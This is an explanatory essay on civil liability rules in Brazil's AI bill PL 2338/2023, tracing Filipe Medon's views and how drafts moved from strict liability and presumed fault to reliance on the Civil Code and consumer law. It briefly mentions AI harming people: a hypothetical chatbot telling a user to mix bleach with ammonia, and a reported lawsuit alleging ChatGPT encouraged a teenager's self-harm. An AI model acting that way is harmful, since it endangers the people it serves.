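# Filipe Medon on civil liability in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

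## Medon, the AI bill and the basics of Brazilian liability law

Filipe Medon is a Brazilian professor of civil law and one of the 18 jurists who drafted the first text of PL 2338/2023, the bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Civil liability, the law that lets people who suffer harm make someone else pay for it, is one of the bill's disputed points. The 2023 text had a separate liability regime for AI, with stricter rules for riskier systems. In December 2024 the Senate approved a version without that regime, under which victims would rely on the Civil Code and the Consumer Defense Code (CDC), Brazil's consumer law of 1990. Medon had praised this choice days earlier, although it removed part of the draft he had helped write.

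Medon teaches at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, and does research at its Center for Technology and Society, according to *Filipe Medon*, his speaker page for the Delphi Forum, a conference in Greece. He has a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law. A second profile, CyberBRICS's *Filipe Medon*, lists him as a member of the Brazilian Institute for Studies on Civil Liability.

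*Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil* (Medon, 2020) came out three years before the bill, so it shows what he thought before the drafting began. It discusses at length accidents with self-driving cars and damage from biased algorithms. For biased algorithms, he argues for what he calls a "dual system" of liability. The phrase suggests that some defendants would be liable only if they were at fault and others regardless of fault, a distinction he made a year later when criticizing an earlier bill. The last chapter covers remedies outside or alongside ordinary lawsuits, including legal personality for AI systems, compulsory insurance and compensation funds. It opens with solidarity as the general guideline for liability in a "society of risks". *Solidariedade* can mean the joint liability of several debtors in Portuguese legal usage, but next to insurance and funds it more likely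 has its social sense, that a community should not leave the victim to bear the loss alone.

The Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission of jurists' final report to the Federal Senate, records that Medon was a member. The members presented the draft and their reasons for it jointly, so the report is a poor guide to what Medon alone believed.

### What a victim has to prove

Anyone who sues for damages in Brazil must prove harm and a causal link between the harm and the defendant. Whether they must also prove fault, meaning that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly, depends on the kind of liability that applies.

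Suppose a driverless delivery van fails to stop at a crossing and breaks the leg of a pedestrian, Ana. She has hospital bills and loses two months' wages. Nobody disputes that the van hit her, so she can easily prove harm and causation.

Under fault-based liability, Ana still has to show that the company running the van did something wrong, such as skipping a software update or sending the van out even though its engineers knew that the sensors failed in heavy rain. If she can't, she pays her own bills. Under presumed fault, the court assumes that the company was careless unless the company proves that it took proper care. Under strict liability, the company pays because its van caused the injury, however careful it was.

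| What the evidence shows | Fault-based liability | Presumed fault | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company was careless | Ana wins | Ana wins | Ana wins |
| Nobody can tell whether it was careless | Ana loses | Ana wins | Ana wins |
| The company took proper care | Ana loses | Ana loses | Ana wins |

A rule or court order reverses the burden of proof when it makes the defendant disprove what the victim would normally have to prove. Presumed fault reverses the burden only for the element of fault. When the cause of an accident remains unclear, presumed fault helps Ana as much as strict liability would. The outcomes differ only if the company has good evidence that it took care, such as test logs and maintenance records. Large developers are the defendants most likely to have kept such records.

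Brazilian law has moved from the left of this table towards the right over more than a century, largely in response to earlier machines. Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, traces this change from the railways onwards. Faster transport brought more accidents and worse ones, and passengers could rarely prove fault because they knew far less than manufacturers and carriers about what had gone wrong. Judges first accepted weaker proof of fault, and later the law presumed it. Statutes then imposed strict liability on particular industries, including nuclear power in 1977 and aviation in 1986. The Constitution of 1988 made the state strictly liable for harm that its agents cause.

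The distinction between the last two columns has not always been clear. Gastaldo counts a 1912 railway decree among the strict liability laws, yet he quotes a treatise by Carlos Roberto Gonçalves that puts railway law under presumed fault.

### Article 927 and the Consumer Defense Code

In traditional Brazilian legal doctrine, fault is the general rule and strict liability is the exception. Two of the exceptions apply well beyond any one industry.

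The first is the sole paragraph of article 927 of the Civil Code of 2002. It makes defendants strictly liable when the activity they normally carry on creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. The clause does not list risky activities, so judges must decide which ones qualify. Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, read it as covering activities with more than ordinary risk at a commission hearing in May 2022, according to the transcript in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). On that reading, a driverless van seems an easy case, but a program that sorts job applications is harder because it can do serious harm without looking dangerous in the way a moving vehicle does.

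The second is the CDC, which generally makes suppliers strictly liable for defective products and services. It also treats a bystander injured by such a product as a consumer.

Gastaldo tests both on self-driving cars. He cites press reports that accidents with Tesla cars on autopilot had killed 17 people in the United States by June 2023, and asks how such a crash would be treated under Brazilian law. The car's user or a pedestrian could sue under the CDC. If the CDC did not apply, he sees no difficulty in suing under article 927. Ana would therefore probably never have to prove that anyone was careless. Brazil already had strict liability for many AI accidents before anyone proposed a statute on AI, so a bill could leave some victims worse off.

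### Why AI strains these rules

An AI system can be opaque, so even a victim with access to it may be unable to find out why it produced a given result. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022) write in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* that companies disclose little about how their systems work, and that explanations an ordinary user could follow hardly exist in practice. The victim therefore lacks the facts needed to build a case of carelessness.

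A British case shows how long a defect can stay hidden, though the program was ordinary accounting software, far simpler than a modern AI model. Gastaldo recounts that the Post Office bought a system named Horizon in 1999 for some 13,000 branches. When the screen froze, clerks would press the enter key again, and Horizon recorded each press as a new payment without alerting them. The false shortfalls led to the conviction of more than 900 branch operators for theft or fraud, and the defect went undiscovered for 16 years.

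Autonomy creates a separate problem. A system that learns from data can behave in ways its makers did not intend and could not easily foresee, and it is hard to prove that someone was careless if they could not have foreseen the result. Scholars disagree about how much this changes. Gastaldo argues that somebody always developed the machine or uses it for some purpose, and that its degree of autonomy does not, for now, alter the legal position of that person or company. This argument is persuasive for strict liability, where foreseeability hardly matters, but it helps much less when liability depends on fault.

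Many people may also be involved. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto report that Medon pointed to designers, programmers, operators and users, any of whom may affect how a system behaves. Ana can see whose name is on the van, but not whether the failure began with the company that trained the vision model, the one that fitted the sensors or the one that planned the route.

Strict liability removes only part of this burden, since the victim must still prove causation. That was simple for Ana, but it is much harder for someone who is refused a loan by a bank's system and suspects that the model gave her a lower score because of her neighbourhood or race. She would have to show that bias, not her income, caused the refusal, and the system's opacity makes this difficult whether or not the law requires her to prove fault.

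### PL 21/2020 and its fault rule

The first AI bill to pass a house of Congress took the opposite approach. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck presented PL 21/2020 in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 4 February 2020. His version prescribed no particular kind of liability. Those who developed and operated AI systems would answer for the systems' decisions as the law provided, according to their functions. On 29 September 2021, the Chamber approved a substitute text (a full replacement draft) by the rapporteur, Deputy Luisa Canziani, under an urgency procedure.

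A new rule in Article 6, item VI, of the substitute text required liability rules for those who develop and operate AI to be based on fault unless a statute provided otherwise. Those rules also had to consider how far each party had actually participated, which specific harms the rules aimed to prevent or remedy, and how a party could show compliance through reasonable efforts consistent with international standards and best market practice. The text kept strict liability for consumer relations and for the state, so the fault rule would have mattered most in other cases, such as when one company's system harmed another company.

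Critics objected to the speed as well as the content. The Chamber took about 19 months, whereas Brazil's data protection law took eight years and its internet law seven. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto take this comparison from the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. On liability, a group of jurists warned in an open letter to the Senate on 27 October 2021 that it would be practically impossible to prove fault against those in the AI supply chain, who would generally escape responsibility. Caitlin Mulholland, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, repeated the point about proof at the May 2022 hearing.

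Schreiber had a more technical complaint, that any contrary statute could easily displace the rule. This is in slight tension with the open letter's warnings, because if article 927 already counts as a statute that provides otherwise, the fault rule might have changed little. The letter's worry makes more sense if it is about how judges would read the two provisions together. With a newer law setting fault as the standard for AI, a court might hesitate to call an AI system a risky activity.

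Another group of jurists defended the rule on 22 February 2022, arguing on the legal news site Consultor Jurídico that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in the technology and to use it. Gastaldo, who reports both sides, considers a return to fault-based liability an unjustifiable step backwards. The investment argument is also somewhat weaker because the bill kept strict liability for consumer relations, which involve a great many AI products.

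Medon published his own criticism in 2021, in an article for the legal site Migalhas. In the title, he presented the issue as a test of full reparation, the principle that compensation must cover the victim's whole loss, and called for urgent changes to the substitute text. According to Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, he wanted the law to distinguish between systems and between defendants. A self-driving car that needs a human driver as a safeguard raises different questions from one that does not. The nature of each party also matters because it determines whether fault-based or strict liability applies. Suppliers in particular would come under the strict liability regime of consumer law. He seems to have objected more to a single standard for every case than to fault-based liability itself.

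The open letter proposed something close to this. It asked the Senate to adopt the wording of an amendment by Deputy Bohn Gass, which the Chamber had rejected. Under that wording, the kind of liability would depend on the type of AI, the risk it created, its degree of autonomy and the nature of the parties. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto favour this approach. They compare PL 21/2020 unfavourably with a European Parliament resolution of October 2020, which recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and presumed fault for operators of other systems.

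The Senate appointed the commission of jurists to prepare a substitute for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and for two other AI bills. Several critics of the fault rule took part. Mendes became the commission's rapporteur. Medon was a member, as was Ana Frazão, who had argued in the press against the case for light regulation. The commission's draft divided AI systems much as the European Parliament had, with strict liability for high-risk and excessive-risk systems and presumed fault for all others.

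### From the commission to the Chamber

The minutes of the opening meeting are the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), and the August date below comes from RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*.

- 17 February 2022: the president of the Senate creates the commission of jurists.
- 30 March 2022: the commission holds its first meeting.
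- 13 May 2022: the commission hears experts on civil liability.
- 6 December 2022: the commission delivers its draft.
- May 2023: Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, president of the Senate, introduces PL 2338/2023.
- 15 August 2023: the Senate approves the creation of the CTIA, its temporary committee on AI.
- December 2024: the Senate approves the bill.
- March 2025: the Senate sends the bill to the Chamber of Deputies.

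## Strict liability, presumed fault and consumer law in the 2023 text

The liability chapter of the 2023 text has three articles. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, took it from the draft the commission of jurists delivered five months earlier. Article 27 sets out who must pay and on what basis, article 28 lists the defences, and article 29 leaves consumer cases to the CDC.

### Who pays under articles 27 and 28

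A supplier develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand, even free of charge. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. Either can be public or private, but a person who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes is not an operator. The chapter would therefore cover the company running the van that hit Ana, but not the owner of a driverless family car. AGORA's unofficial English translation, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), uses "provider" instead of "supplier".

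Under article 27, a supplier or operator whose system causes harm must repair it in full, whether the harm is financial or moral (such as humiliation), individual or collective. This applies however autonomous the system is, so a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system learned the harmful behaviour by itself.

The supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system is strictly liable "to the extent of its participation in the harm". For all other systems, the court presumes that whoever caused the harm was at fault and reverses the burden of proof in the victim's favour. Some English summaries merge these two rules, although only the second lets a company avoid liability by proving it was careful.

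Article 17 lists 14 high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, border control and driverless vehicles that may endanger people. The bill prohibits excessive-risk uses, such as harmful subliminal manipulation. Strict liability probably adds little in these cases, because deploying a prohibited system already breaks the law, so victims would rarely struggle to show fault.

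Article 28 exempts defendants from liability if they prove that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. It also exempts them if they prove that the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an "external" fortuitous event, meaning one outside the normal risks of the business. A lightning strike might qualify, but a bug in the defendant's own software would not. The article does not list proof of care as a defence, but it must still be one for lower-risk systems, because a presumption of fault that nobody could rebut would amount to strict liability.

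It is less clear whether the reversal of the burden of proof requires the defendant to disprove only fault, or causation as well. The narrower reading is more likely, because the reversal appears only in the rule for lower-risk systems. If it covered causation, victims of those systems would get help in proving it, while victims of high-risk systems would get none from the chapter. On the narrower reading, the woman who suspects that a bank's model refused her a loan because of her race would still have to prove it, unless the judge shifted the burden under another law.

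### Consumer cases under article 29

Article 29 keeps harm in consumer relations under the CDC, "without prejudice" to the rest of the bill. Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumer association, explains in a submission to the Senate that a product or service is defective under the CDC if it lacks the safety people can expect of it. Inadequate information about use and risks can also make a supplier liable. Idec adds that the whole supply chain is jointly liable, including developers of software and algorithms.

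A consumer is a person or company that buys or uses a product or service as its final user. Bystanders have the same protection under article 17 of the CDC. Suppliers can avoid liability by proving that they did not put the product on the market, that it had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. Proving that they took care is not enough. The main exception is for doctors, lawyers and other independent professionals, who are liable only if they were at fault.

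The CDC also lets a judge reverse the burden of proof if the consumer's account is plausible or if the consumer would have difficulty producing the evidence. People who cannot inspect the AI system that harmed them will often have that difficulty.

| | High-risk or excessive-risk system, no consumer relation | Other system, no consumer relation | Consumer relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict | Presumed fault | Strict, if there is a defect |
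| Does proof of care free the defendant? | No | Yes | No, except for independent professionals |
| Does proof that there was no defect free the defendant? | No | Only if it also proves care | Yes |
| Several defendants | Each liable "to the extent of its participation" | No rule in the chapter | Jointly liable |

The third row shows that the CDC is not always the best law for a victim. Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Studies on Civil Liability, made a similar point at the May 2022 hearing on liability, explaining that a claim under the CDC requires a defect, whereas a claim for risky activities under article 927 does not (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Article 27 of the bill requires no defect either. A consumer harmed by a high-risk system that worked as designed might therefore prefer the bill to the CDC, and she could cite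 the words "without prejudice" to argue that she can use it.

Most consumers would gain little from the two-level scheme, because the CDC already gives them strict liability. The scheme matters mainly for other victims, such as job applicants and businesses harmed by another company's system.

### A job applicant, a fruit exporter and a chatbot user

Carla applies for a job at a supermarket chain, and a screening program rejects her. The chain licensed the program from a software company. Carla bought nothing from either company, so the CDC probably does not apply. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the chain is strictly liable as operator and the software company as supplier.

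Carla still has to prove that the program caused a harm the law recognizes. Rejection because of her race or sex would qualify, but losing the job to a better candidate would not. Article 12 of the bill also prohibits apparently neutral criteria that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. Article 8 lets Carla ask for the main factors behind the decision, and she should get an answer within 15 days, or 30 in a complex case. If the answer helps her prove discrimination, neither company can avoid liability by showing that it tested the program for bias. By contrast, she could not be sure of strict liability under article 927.

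The second rule applies, for example, to a haulage company that uses a scheduling program to allocate loading slots at a shared warehouse, because this kind of scheduling is not on the high-risk list. Suppose the program wrongly cancels a fruit exporter's slot and the fruit spoils. The exporter would struggle to rely on the CDC, because it has no contract with the haulier or the program's developer and is not a final user of the program.

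The exporter must prove its loss and show that the cancellation caused it. The court then presumes fault. The haulier can rebut the presumption with records showing that it tested the program, installed updates and had staff check the schedule. The developer can offer similar evidence about its own work. If both succeed, the exporter bears the loss, though it would still be better off than under the ordinary fault rule.

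Suppose Davi asks a cleaning-products company's chatbot how to remove a stain. It tells him to mix bleach with ammonia, and the fumes injure him and his daughter. The chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so under article 27 alone the company could avoid liability by proving that it had tested the chatbot carefully. Under the CDC, that evidence would not help, because such advice falls far short of the safety a customer can expect. Davi's daughter never used the chatbot, but the CDC protects her equally, as a bystander. If Davi did not save the conversation, the judge can require the company to prove what its chatbot wrote.

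Causation is much harder to prove when the harm depends on a person's own decision. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, discusses a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged and guided his self-harm over several months. Mulholland doubts that traditional theories of causation can settle whether a probabilistic system's answers caused such an act. Strict liability under the CDC or article 27 would not settle it either.

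### The commission's reasons

There is no known analysis of articles 27 to 29 by Medon, so the stated reasons for the scheme are those of the commission as a whole. The closest evidence of his own thinking comes from the May 2022 hearing, which he moderated with Danilo Doneda, another member. Medon said the guiding aim should be full reparation for victims, as the Constitution requires, combined with scientific and economic development. He also questioned whether Brazil needed to legislate on liability for AI, and said that different kinds of AI create different risks and so need different legal solutions.

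He then asked the panel whether liability rules that varied with risk would fit Brazilian law. If so, he asked, would two levels be enough, and should the statute list the activities at each level in an annex? He asked these questions as moderator, so they do not show that he favoured the scheme.

Those who answered gave it little support. Caitlin Mulholland thought such a classification would be premature. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, of the State University of Rio de Janeiro, found the idea intelligent and interesting but thought Brazil was not ready to grade AI risks. Both also doubted that the bill should deal with civil liability at all. Doneda himself told the hearing that the commission thought the link between risk and liability needed more study. Seven months later, the commission made that link the basis of its liability chapter.

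The commission explained its choice briefly in the statement of reasons that opens its final report, published by the Senado Federal. It wrote that it had chosen a regime covering both suppliers and operators, who would owe full reparation whatever the system's autonomy. It presented the two levels as an application of the draft's general principle that rules should become stricter as risk increases. In the statement, the commission did not reply to the experts who had advised against this or explain why classes designed for regulatory duties should determine what victims have to prove.

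Mulholland later defended the scheme more fully than the commission did. In 2022 she had called it "maleficent" to put any liability rules in the bill, but her 2026 article praises the scheme as a system of incentives. In her view, it pushed companies to assess risks, document their decisions and prevent harm to avoid or reduce their liability. This argument works well for lower-risk systems, where good records can rebut the presumption of fault. It is less convincing for high-risk systems, where liability is strict and records of careful work are no defence. Strict liability still gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it would have to pay for, but the bill required it to keep logs, run tests and carry out impact assessments anyway.

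### Risk classes as a basis for compensation

Because the bill lists high-risk uses, companies can see in advance which rule applies to them, and courts do not have to decide from scratch whether an activity such as hiring is risky. But regulators classify systems by their purpose before anything goes wrong, whereas compensation concerns a particular harm that has already happened, and a system that seems harmless in general can still injure someone badly.

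Mulholland reports a case from the São Paulo state court that shows the difficulty. A professional announcer claimed that an advertising campaign had used his voice without permission, through an AI voice tool. The first judge dismissed the claim, but in October 2024 the appeal court annulled that judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Voice generation is not on the bill's high-risk list, so the 2023 text would have presumed the advertiser's fault without making it strictly liable. But the announcer's main problem was proving that the voice was his, and on the narrower reading neither strict liability nor presumed fault would have helped him do so.

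Under article 13, suppliers also classify their own systems before release and keep a record of the assessment. The authority in charge of the law can later move a system into a higher class. But the bill contains no rule on whether a judge in a damages case can do the same, or whether a new classification affects harm that has already occurred. The authority can add a use to the high-risk list on several grounds, including that a similar system has already caused damage. The first victims of a new kind of accident could therefore have weaker claims than later ones.

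A low classification might even leave some victims worse off than they are under existing law. Under article 927, a court can apply strict liability to an activity it considers risky. If that activity is not on the bill's list, the defendant can argue that the bill's newer and more specific rule replaces strict liability with presumed fault. The victim could reply that article 44 of the bill preserves rights under other Brazilian laws, but it is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

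The CDC and the 2023 text also conflict over doctors' liability. Guedes told the hearing that a doctor who follows an AI application's recommendation would probably remain liable only for fault, under the CDC's exception for independent professionals. Under the 2023 text, however, diagnostic AI is high-risk and a doctor who uses it at work is an operator, so article 27 points to strict liability. Article 29 applies the CDC to the patient's claim but also keeps the bill's other rules applicable, so a court could justify either fault-based or strict liability.

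### Joint liability and Idec's proposal

The words "to the extent of its participation" matter most when one defendant cannot pay. Suppose Carla wins R$100,000 and the court attributes 70 percent of the harm to the software company, which has gone bankrupt, and 30 percent to the supermarket chain. If they are jointly liable, she can collect the whole sum from the chain, which must then try to recover R$70,000 from the bankrupt company. If each owes only its own share, she gets R$30,000.

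Mulholland reads the phrase as proportional liability and approves of it because it recognizes that many parties shape an AI system. At the commission's hearings, Gustavo Camargo had argued for dividing responsibility along the supply chain and warned that rules ignoring the differences between companies could hurt the weakest suppliers. Rosenvald preferred strict and joint liability, with the defendants arguing about fault among themselves afterwards.

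Proportional liability is hard to reconcile with the duty of full reparation in the same article, since Carla would lose R$70,000 she had proved she was owed. Someone would also have to measure each company's share, which is difficult when the system is opaque. A court could avoid the first problem by applying the shares only between the defendants, after the victim has received full payment. But the phrase describes how suppliers and operators are liable for the harm, so the proportional reading is more natural.

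The rule for lower-risk systems does not contain the phrase, so the Civil Code's general rule, which makes those who cause the same harm jointly liable, could apply to them. The fruit exporter might then recover its whole loss from either company, while Carla, who was harmed by a higher-risk system, could recover only a share from each.

On 8 May 2024 Idec asked Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, to make suppliers and operators strictly and jointly liable for all AI systems, which would remove both the difference between classes and the division into shares. The committee's draft at the time kept the two-level wording in a renumbered article 32. Idec proposed replacing both levels with a single rule that referred to the CDC and the Civil Code.

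Idec mainly argued that reversing the burden of proof is not enough, since even judges may not understand how an AI system works. It also feared that companies would monitor their products less if they could escape liability by disproving fault. Idec overstates the problem when it suggests that victims would need to understand the exact failure before they could sue, because under presumed fault an unexplained failure counts against the defendant. But victims will often be unable to check a company's evidence that it took proper care.

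Idec also objected that the bill conflicted with the Constitution, which makes public bodies and private providers of public services strictly liable. The bill's definition of an operator includes public bodies, so the lower level, read literally, would let a ministry avoid paying for harm from a low-risk system by proving that it had been careful. Idec called this flagrantly unconstitutional. Courts would have to apply the Constitution over the bill, and an express exception for the state would have solved the problem without making every private company strictly liable.

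## The Senate's removal of separate AI liability rules and Medon's case for it

A month after Idec's submission, the rapporteur met half of its request by replacing the two levels of liability with a reference to the CDC and the Civil Code, but he did not make liability strict for every AI system.

### The drafts of 2024

Senator Eduardo Gomes presented his preliminary substitute text on 24 April, according to the legal news site Mondaq. This draft, which Idec commented on, still had the two levels. Gomes dropped the scheme in his first formal report, which *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA* (Dalmoro, 2025) dates to 7 June.

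Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, explained the change in two sentences. He wrote that the new text applied the general rules of the Civil Code and the CDC because many AI systems were already a settled part of daily life and experience had shown these laws to be adequate. His examples of settled systems, earlier in the report, included spelling checkers, antivirus programs, spam filters and video games. These rarely injure anyone, and the 2023 text did not make their suppliers strictly liable. Gomes also wrote that other systems need more care, such as those that select students or decide who receives public benefits, but he did not explain why the general rules were adequate for them too.

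The June draft required judges choosing a liability regime to consider the system's autonomy and risk, the nature of the parties, and the impact on the people affected, especially on their fundamental rights. Judges applying article 927 of the Civil Code, the clause on risky activities, also had to assess whether the system was high-risk under the bill. Victims of high-risk systems might therefore have established strict liability through that article.

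Gomes read out a revised version on 4 July. IAB's *Parecer*, an opinion by the Brazilian lawyers' institute, quotes two liability articles from that version and asks the Senate to delete the "sole paragraph" of one of them. That article had two paragraphs in June, so the one about article 927 was probably no longer in the July version. The July version also required judges to reverse the burden of proof when certain conditions were met, whereas the June version had left this to their discretion.

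Further revisions followed on 28 November and 3 December, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The CTIA approved the bill on 5 December and the full Senate on 10 December. The July wording on the burden of proof reappears almost unchanged in the approved text, so the autumn negotiations probably had little effect on liability.

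| | 2023 text | June 2024 draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability outside consumer relations | Strict liability or presumed fault | Civil Code and special laws | Civil Code and special laws |
| Role of the risk class | Decides the regime | One of several criteria, and relevant to article 927 | One of several criteria |
| Reversal of the burden of proof | Automatic for lower-risk systems, probably for fault only | At the judge's discretion | Mandatory if the conditions are met, for any element of the claim |
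| Consumer relations | CDC | CDC | CDC |

### Articles 35 to 39 of the approved text

Article 35 leaves harm in consumer relations to the CDC, much as article 29 did in 2023. Article 36 leaves other harm to the Civil Code and special laws. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the article's sole paragraph requires the choice of regime in each case to take account of the system's autonomy and degree of risk, the nature of the parties, and whether the law already has a liability regime for them.

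It is unclear how much power the criteria give a judge. Article 36 keeps these cases under the Civil Code, so the criteria most likely help the judge decide whether an activity is risky enough for article 927. A bolder judge might treat them as an independent reason to impose strict liability. The criteria closely resemble the amendment that critics of PL 21/2020 supported in their 2021 open letter, and they allow the distinctions between systems and between defendants that Medon called for that year.

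Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is *hipossuficiente* (at a disadvantage in money, knowledge or access to evidence) or when the way the AI system works makes it excessively burdensome for the victim to prove the requirements of civil liability. Those requirements include causation as well as fault, which removes a doubt about the 2023 text. The article applies to AI systems of every risk class. If the judge reverses the burden on fault, the defendant has to prove that it took care, so fault is still presumed for victims who meet either condition.

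Article 38 keeps companies liable for harm to others during supervised testing of new systems, and article 39 preserves liability rules in special laws. The results for the three victims in the earlier examples would be:

- Carla, the rejected job applicant, can rely on strict liability only if the judge considers automated hiring a risky activity under article 927, but article 37 may spare her from having to prove fault or causation.
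- The fruit exporter must prove that the haulier or the developer was at fault, unless the judge reverses the burden under article 37.
- Davi and his daughter, whom the chatbot's advice injured, keep their strict liability claim under the CDC.

Carla also gains because, without article 27's division into shares, the Civil Code's general rule of joint liability applies. She could collect the whole sum from the supermarket chain even if the software company was bankrupt. Gomes put the words "to the extent of its participation" back into the bill on 5 December, but in article 32, which concerns cooperation between companies rather than compensation.

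### Medon's statement and the hearing of May 2022

Medon gave his view on 4 December 2024, the day before the committee vote, in *O conceito de inteligência artificial e o direito à imagem*, his slides for a hearing of a Chamber of Deputies committee. Only one bullet point deals with liability as a whole. In it, he called it important not to create a separate liability regime, because he thought Brazilian law already dealt with the problem satisfactorily. He credited this choice to the bill's "final version", meaning the draft then pending in the Senate. On the same slide he supported regulation according to risk, so he was not rejecting risk classes in general. He did not mention articles 27 to 29 or explain how his view related to the commission's draft.

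The idea had already come up at the commission's hearing of 13 May 2022, where Medon put full reparation first and asked whether Brazil needed to legislate on AI liability at all. Anderson Schreiber, who had supervised Medon's book on AI and civil liability, gave the fullest argument that it did not, according to Senado Federal's minutes. He recalled that they had repeatedly had difficulty with general rules, because the answer to a question about a driverless car changed with its degree of autonomy and with whether the victim was its occupant, a pedestrian or someone in another car.

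Schreiber called AI an instrument, even when it is highly autonomous. He argued that any harm comes from the activities people use it in and how they organize those activities, so the activity should determine the liability regime. He compared a single regime for all AI to a single regime for every medical technique. He pointed out that the CDC already treats a company differently from an independent professional, even when both use the same technique. He concluded that AI does not by itself create a gap in Brazilian law, which already has rules for these activities.

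Medon never set out his reasoning in full, but his statements and Schreiber's fit together as follows:

1. The main purpose of civil liability is full reparation for victims (Medon, 2022).
2. AI systems create different risks and so need different legal solutions (Medon, 2022).
3. The activity in which someone uses AI should decide the regime, not the technology (Schreiber, 2022).
4. Brazilian law already has liability rules for those activities (Schreiber, 2022).
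5. These rules deal with harm from AI satisfactorily (Medon, 2024).
6. Brazil should therefore not create a separate regime for AI (Medon, 2024).

The third step works better against PL 21/2020, the bill Schreiber was criticizing at the time, than against the 2023 text. PL 21/2020 made fault the general rule for AI. The 2023 text had two regimes and assigned systems to them largely by use, so software used for hiring or credit scoring came under strict liability. Someone who accepts that the activity should determine the liability regime could still support a list of activities. Schreiber would probably reply that two regimes are too few. He told the hearing that liability rules would be useful only if they were very specific, and that such detail would dominate a general bill.

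The other experts supplied good evidence for the fourth step. Nelson Rosenvald pointed to articles 932 and 933 of the Civil Code, which make employers liable, even without fault, for harm their employees cause at work. He thought courts could treat a robot like an employee, so a hospital would have to pay for harm caused by a surgical robot's unpredictable behavior, even if the hospital had been careful. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes cited decisions of the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, that hold car owners strictly liable when someone who borrows the car carelessly causes an accident. She expected courts to treat owners of driverless cars similarly. The 2023 liability chapter did not cover private owners, so existing law may protect some victims whom the separate regime would have left out.

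The fifth step is the hardest to defend. Caitlin Mulholland agreed with Schreiber in 2022, but she told the same hearing that courts had very rarely applied the general clause on risky activities in article 927. The CDC covers many cases, but people like Carla depend on that clause. Rosenvald also saw a problem within consumer law, where a supplier might argue that its product had no defect because the machine that caused the harm was working exactly as it should. Medon himself asked whether an autonomous act by a learning system counts as a defect, or whether the harm should create a presumption of one. Mulholland thought a system was defective if nobody could explain it. Rosenvald preferred to define duties in advance, such as providing an emergency shutdown and updating software for as long as it is on the market, and to treat a breach as a defect. A court could adopt either proposal,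 but neither was settled law.

Even if existing law is satisfactory, that is a reason to leave liability out of the bill only if a separate regime would not improve on it. Guedes suggested that it might not, because specialists in other fields tend to write bad liability rules. She cited an article in Brazil's intellectual property law that confuses damages with unjust enrichment. This seems more like a reason to involve liability experts than to leave the subject out, and the commission had at least one such expert in Medon. Still, towards the end of the hearing, Clara Iglesias Keller, another member of the commission, said it was already clear that the bill should not contain liability rules.

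### Mulholland's case against the general reference

By 2026 Mulholland had come to the opposite conclusion about the bill. She argues that the approved text mostly repeats existing law and leaves the difficult questions to judges. She says it lacks adequate rules on causation, on dividing responsibility among several companies, and on preventing harm, though she does not claim that special legislation is always better. Medon's slides contain no reply to these objections, so the replies below are ones a defender of his view could make.

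Mulholland illustrates the problem of causation with a lawsuit that parents brought against OpenAI over their teenager's suicide. She proposes that courts could presume causation in some such cases if the victim proves the harm and shows that the defendant's activity created a risk of it. The harm would also have to be a typical result of that risk. Statistics could help, for example by showing how often a particular kind of system leads to that harm.

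A defender of the approved text could reply that articles 27 to 29 contained no such presumption, so restoring them would not fix the problem, and that article 37 at least allows the burden on causation to shift. The parents' lawsuit also relies on ordinary legal claims, including defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence, and a Brazilian family could make a similar claim under the CDC. These are good arguments against restoring the 2023 scheme, but they do not show that the approved text is sufficient. A company would find it very hard to prove that its chatbot did not contribute to a death, so the decision to reverse the burden could decide the case. Yet the bill does not define when proof becomes "excessively" burdensome, and Mulholland worries that victims who can afford technical experts will find it easier to persuade a judge.

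Mulholland's other main example is the São Paulo announcer's lawsuit. The defendant, an association of shopkeepers at a shopping centre, showed that the voice came from Microsoft's Azure software, and the first judge dismissed the claim on that basis. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that generative AI draws on existing material, so an artificial voice might still be the announcer's own. It held that the user of such software has a duty of care and that both user and developer can be responsible. Mulholland objects that the judges had to work out these standards themselves because no statute provided them. She adds that a victim can hardly prove that his voice was in a model's training data.

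The same facts also support the other side. The court rejected the defence that "the AI did it" without an AI statute, and article 37 would help with the missing evidence. But the decision did not award compensation, so it is equally weak evidence that existing law works or that it fails. Medon cites this appeal in his slides as a precedent in the making, but he does so when discussing image rights, not to support his view on liability.

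Mulholland's preference for proportional liability is less persuasive if full reparation is the priority. Joint liability is clearly better for the victim, though it may be hard on a small developer, which could have to pay the whole sum and then try to recover most of it from others.

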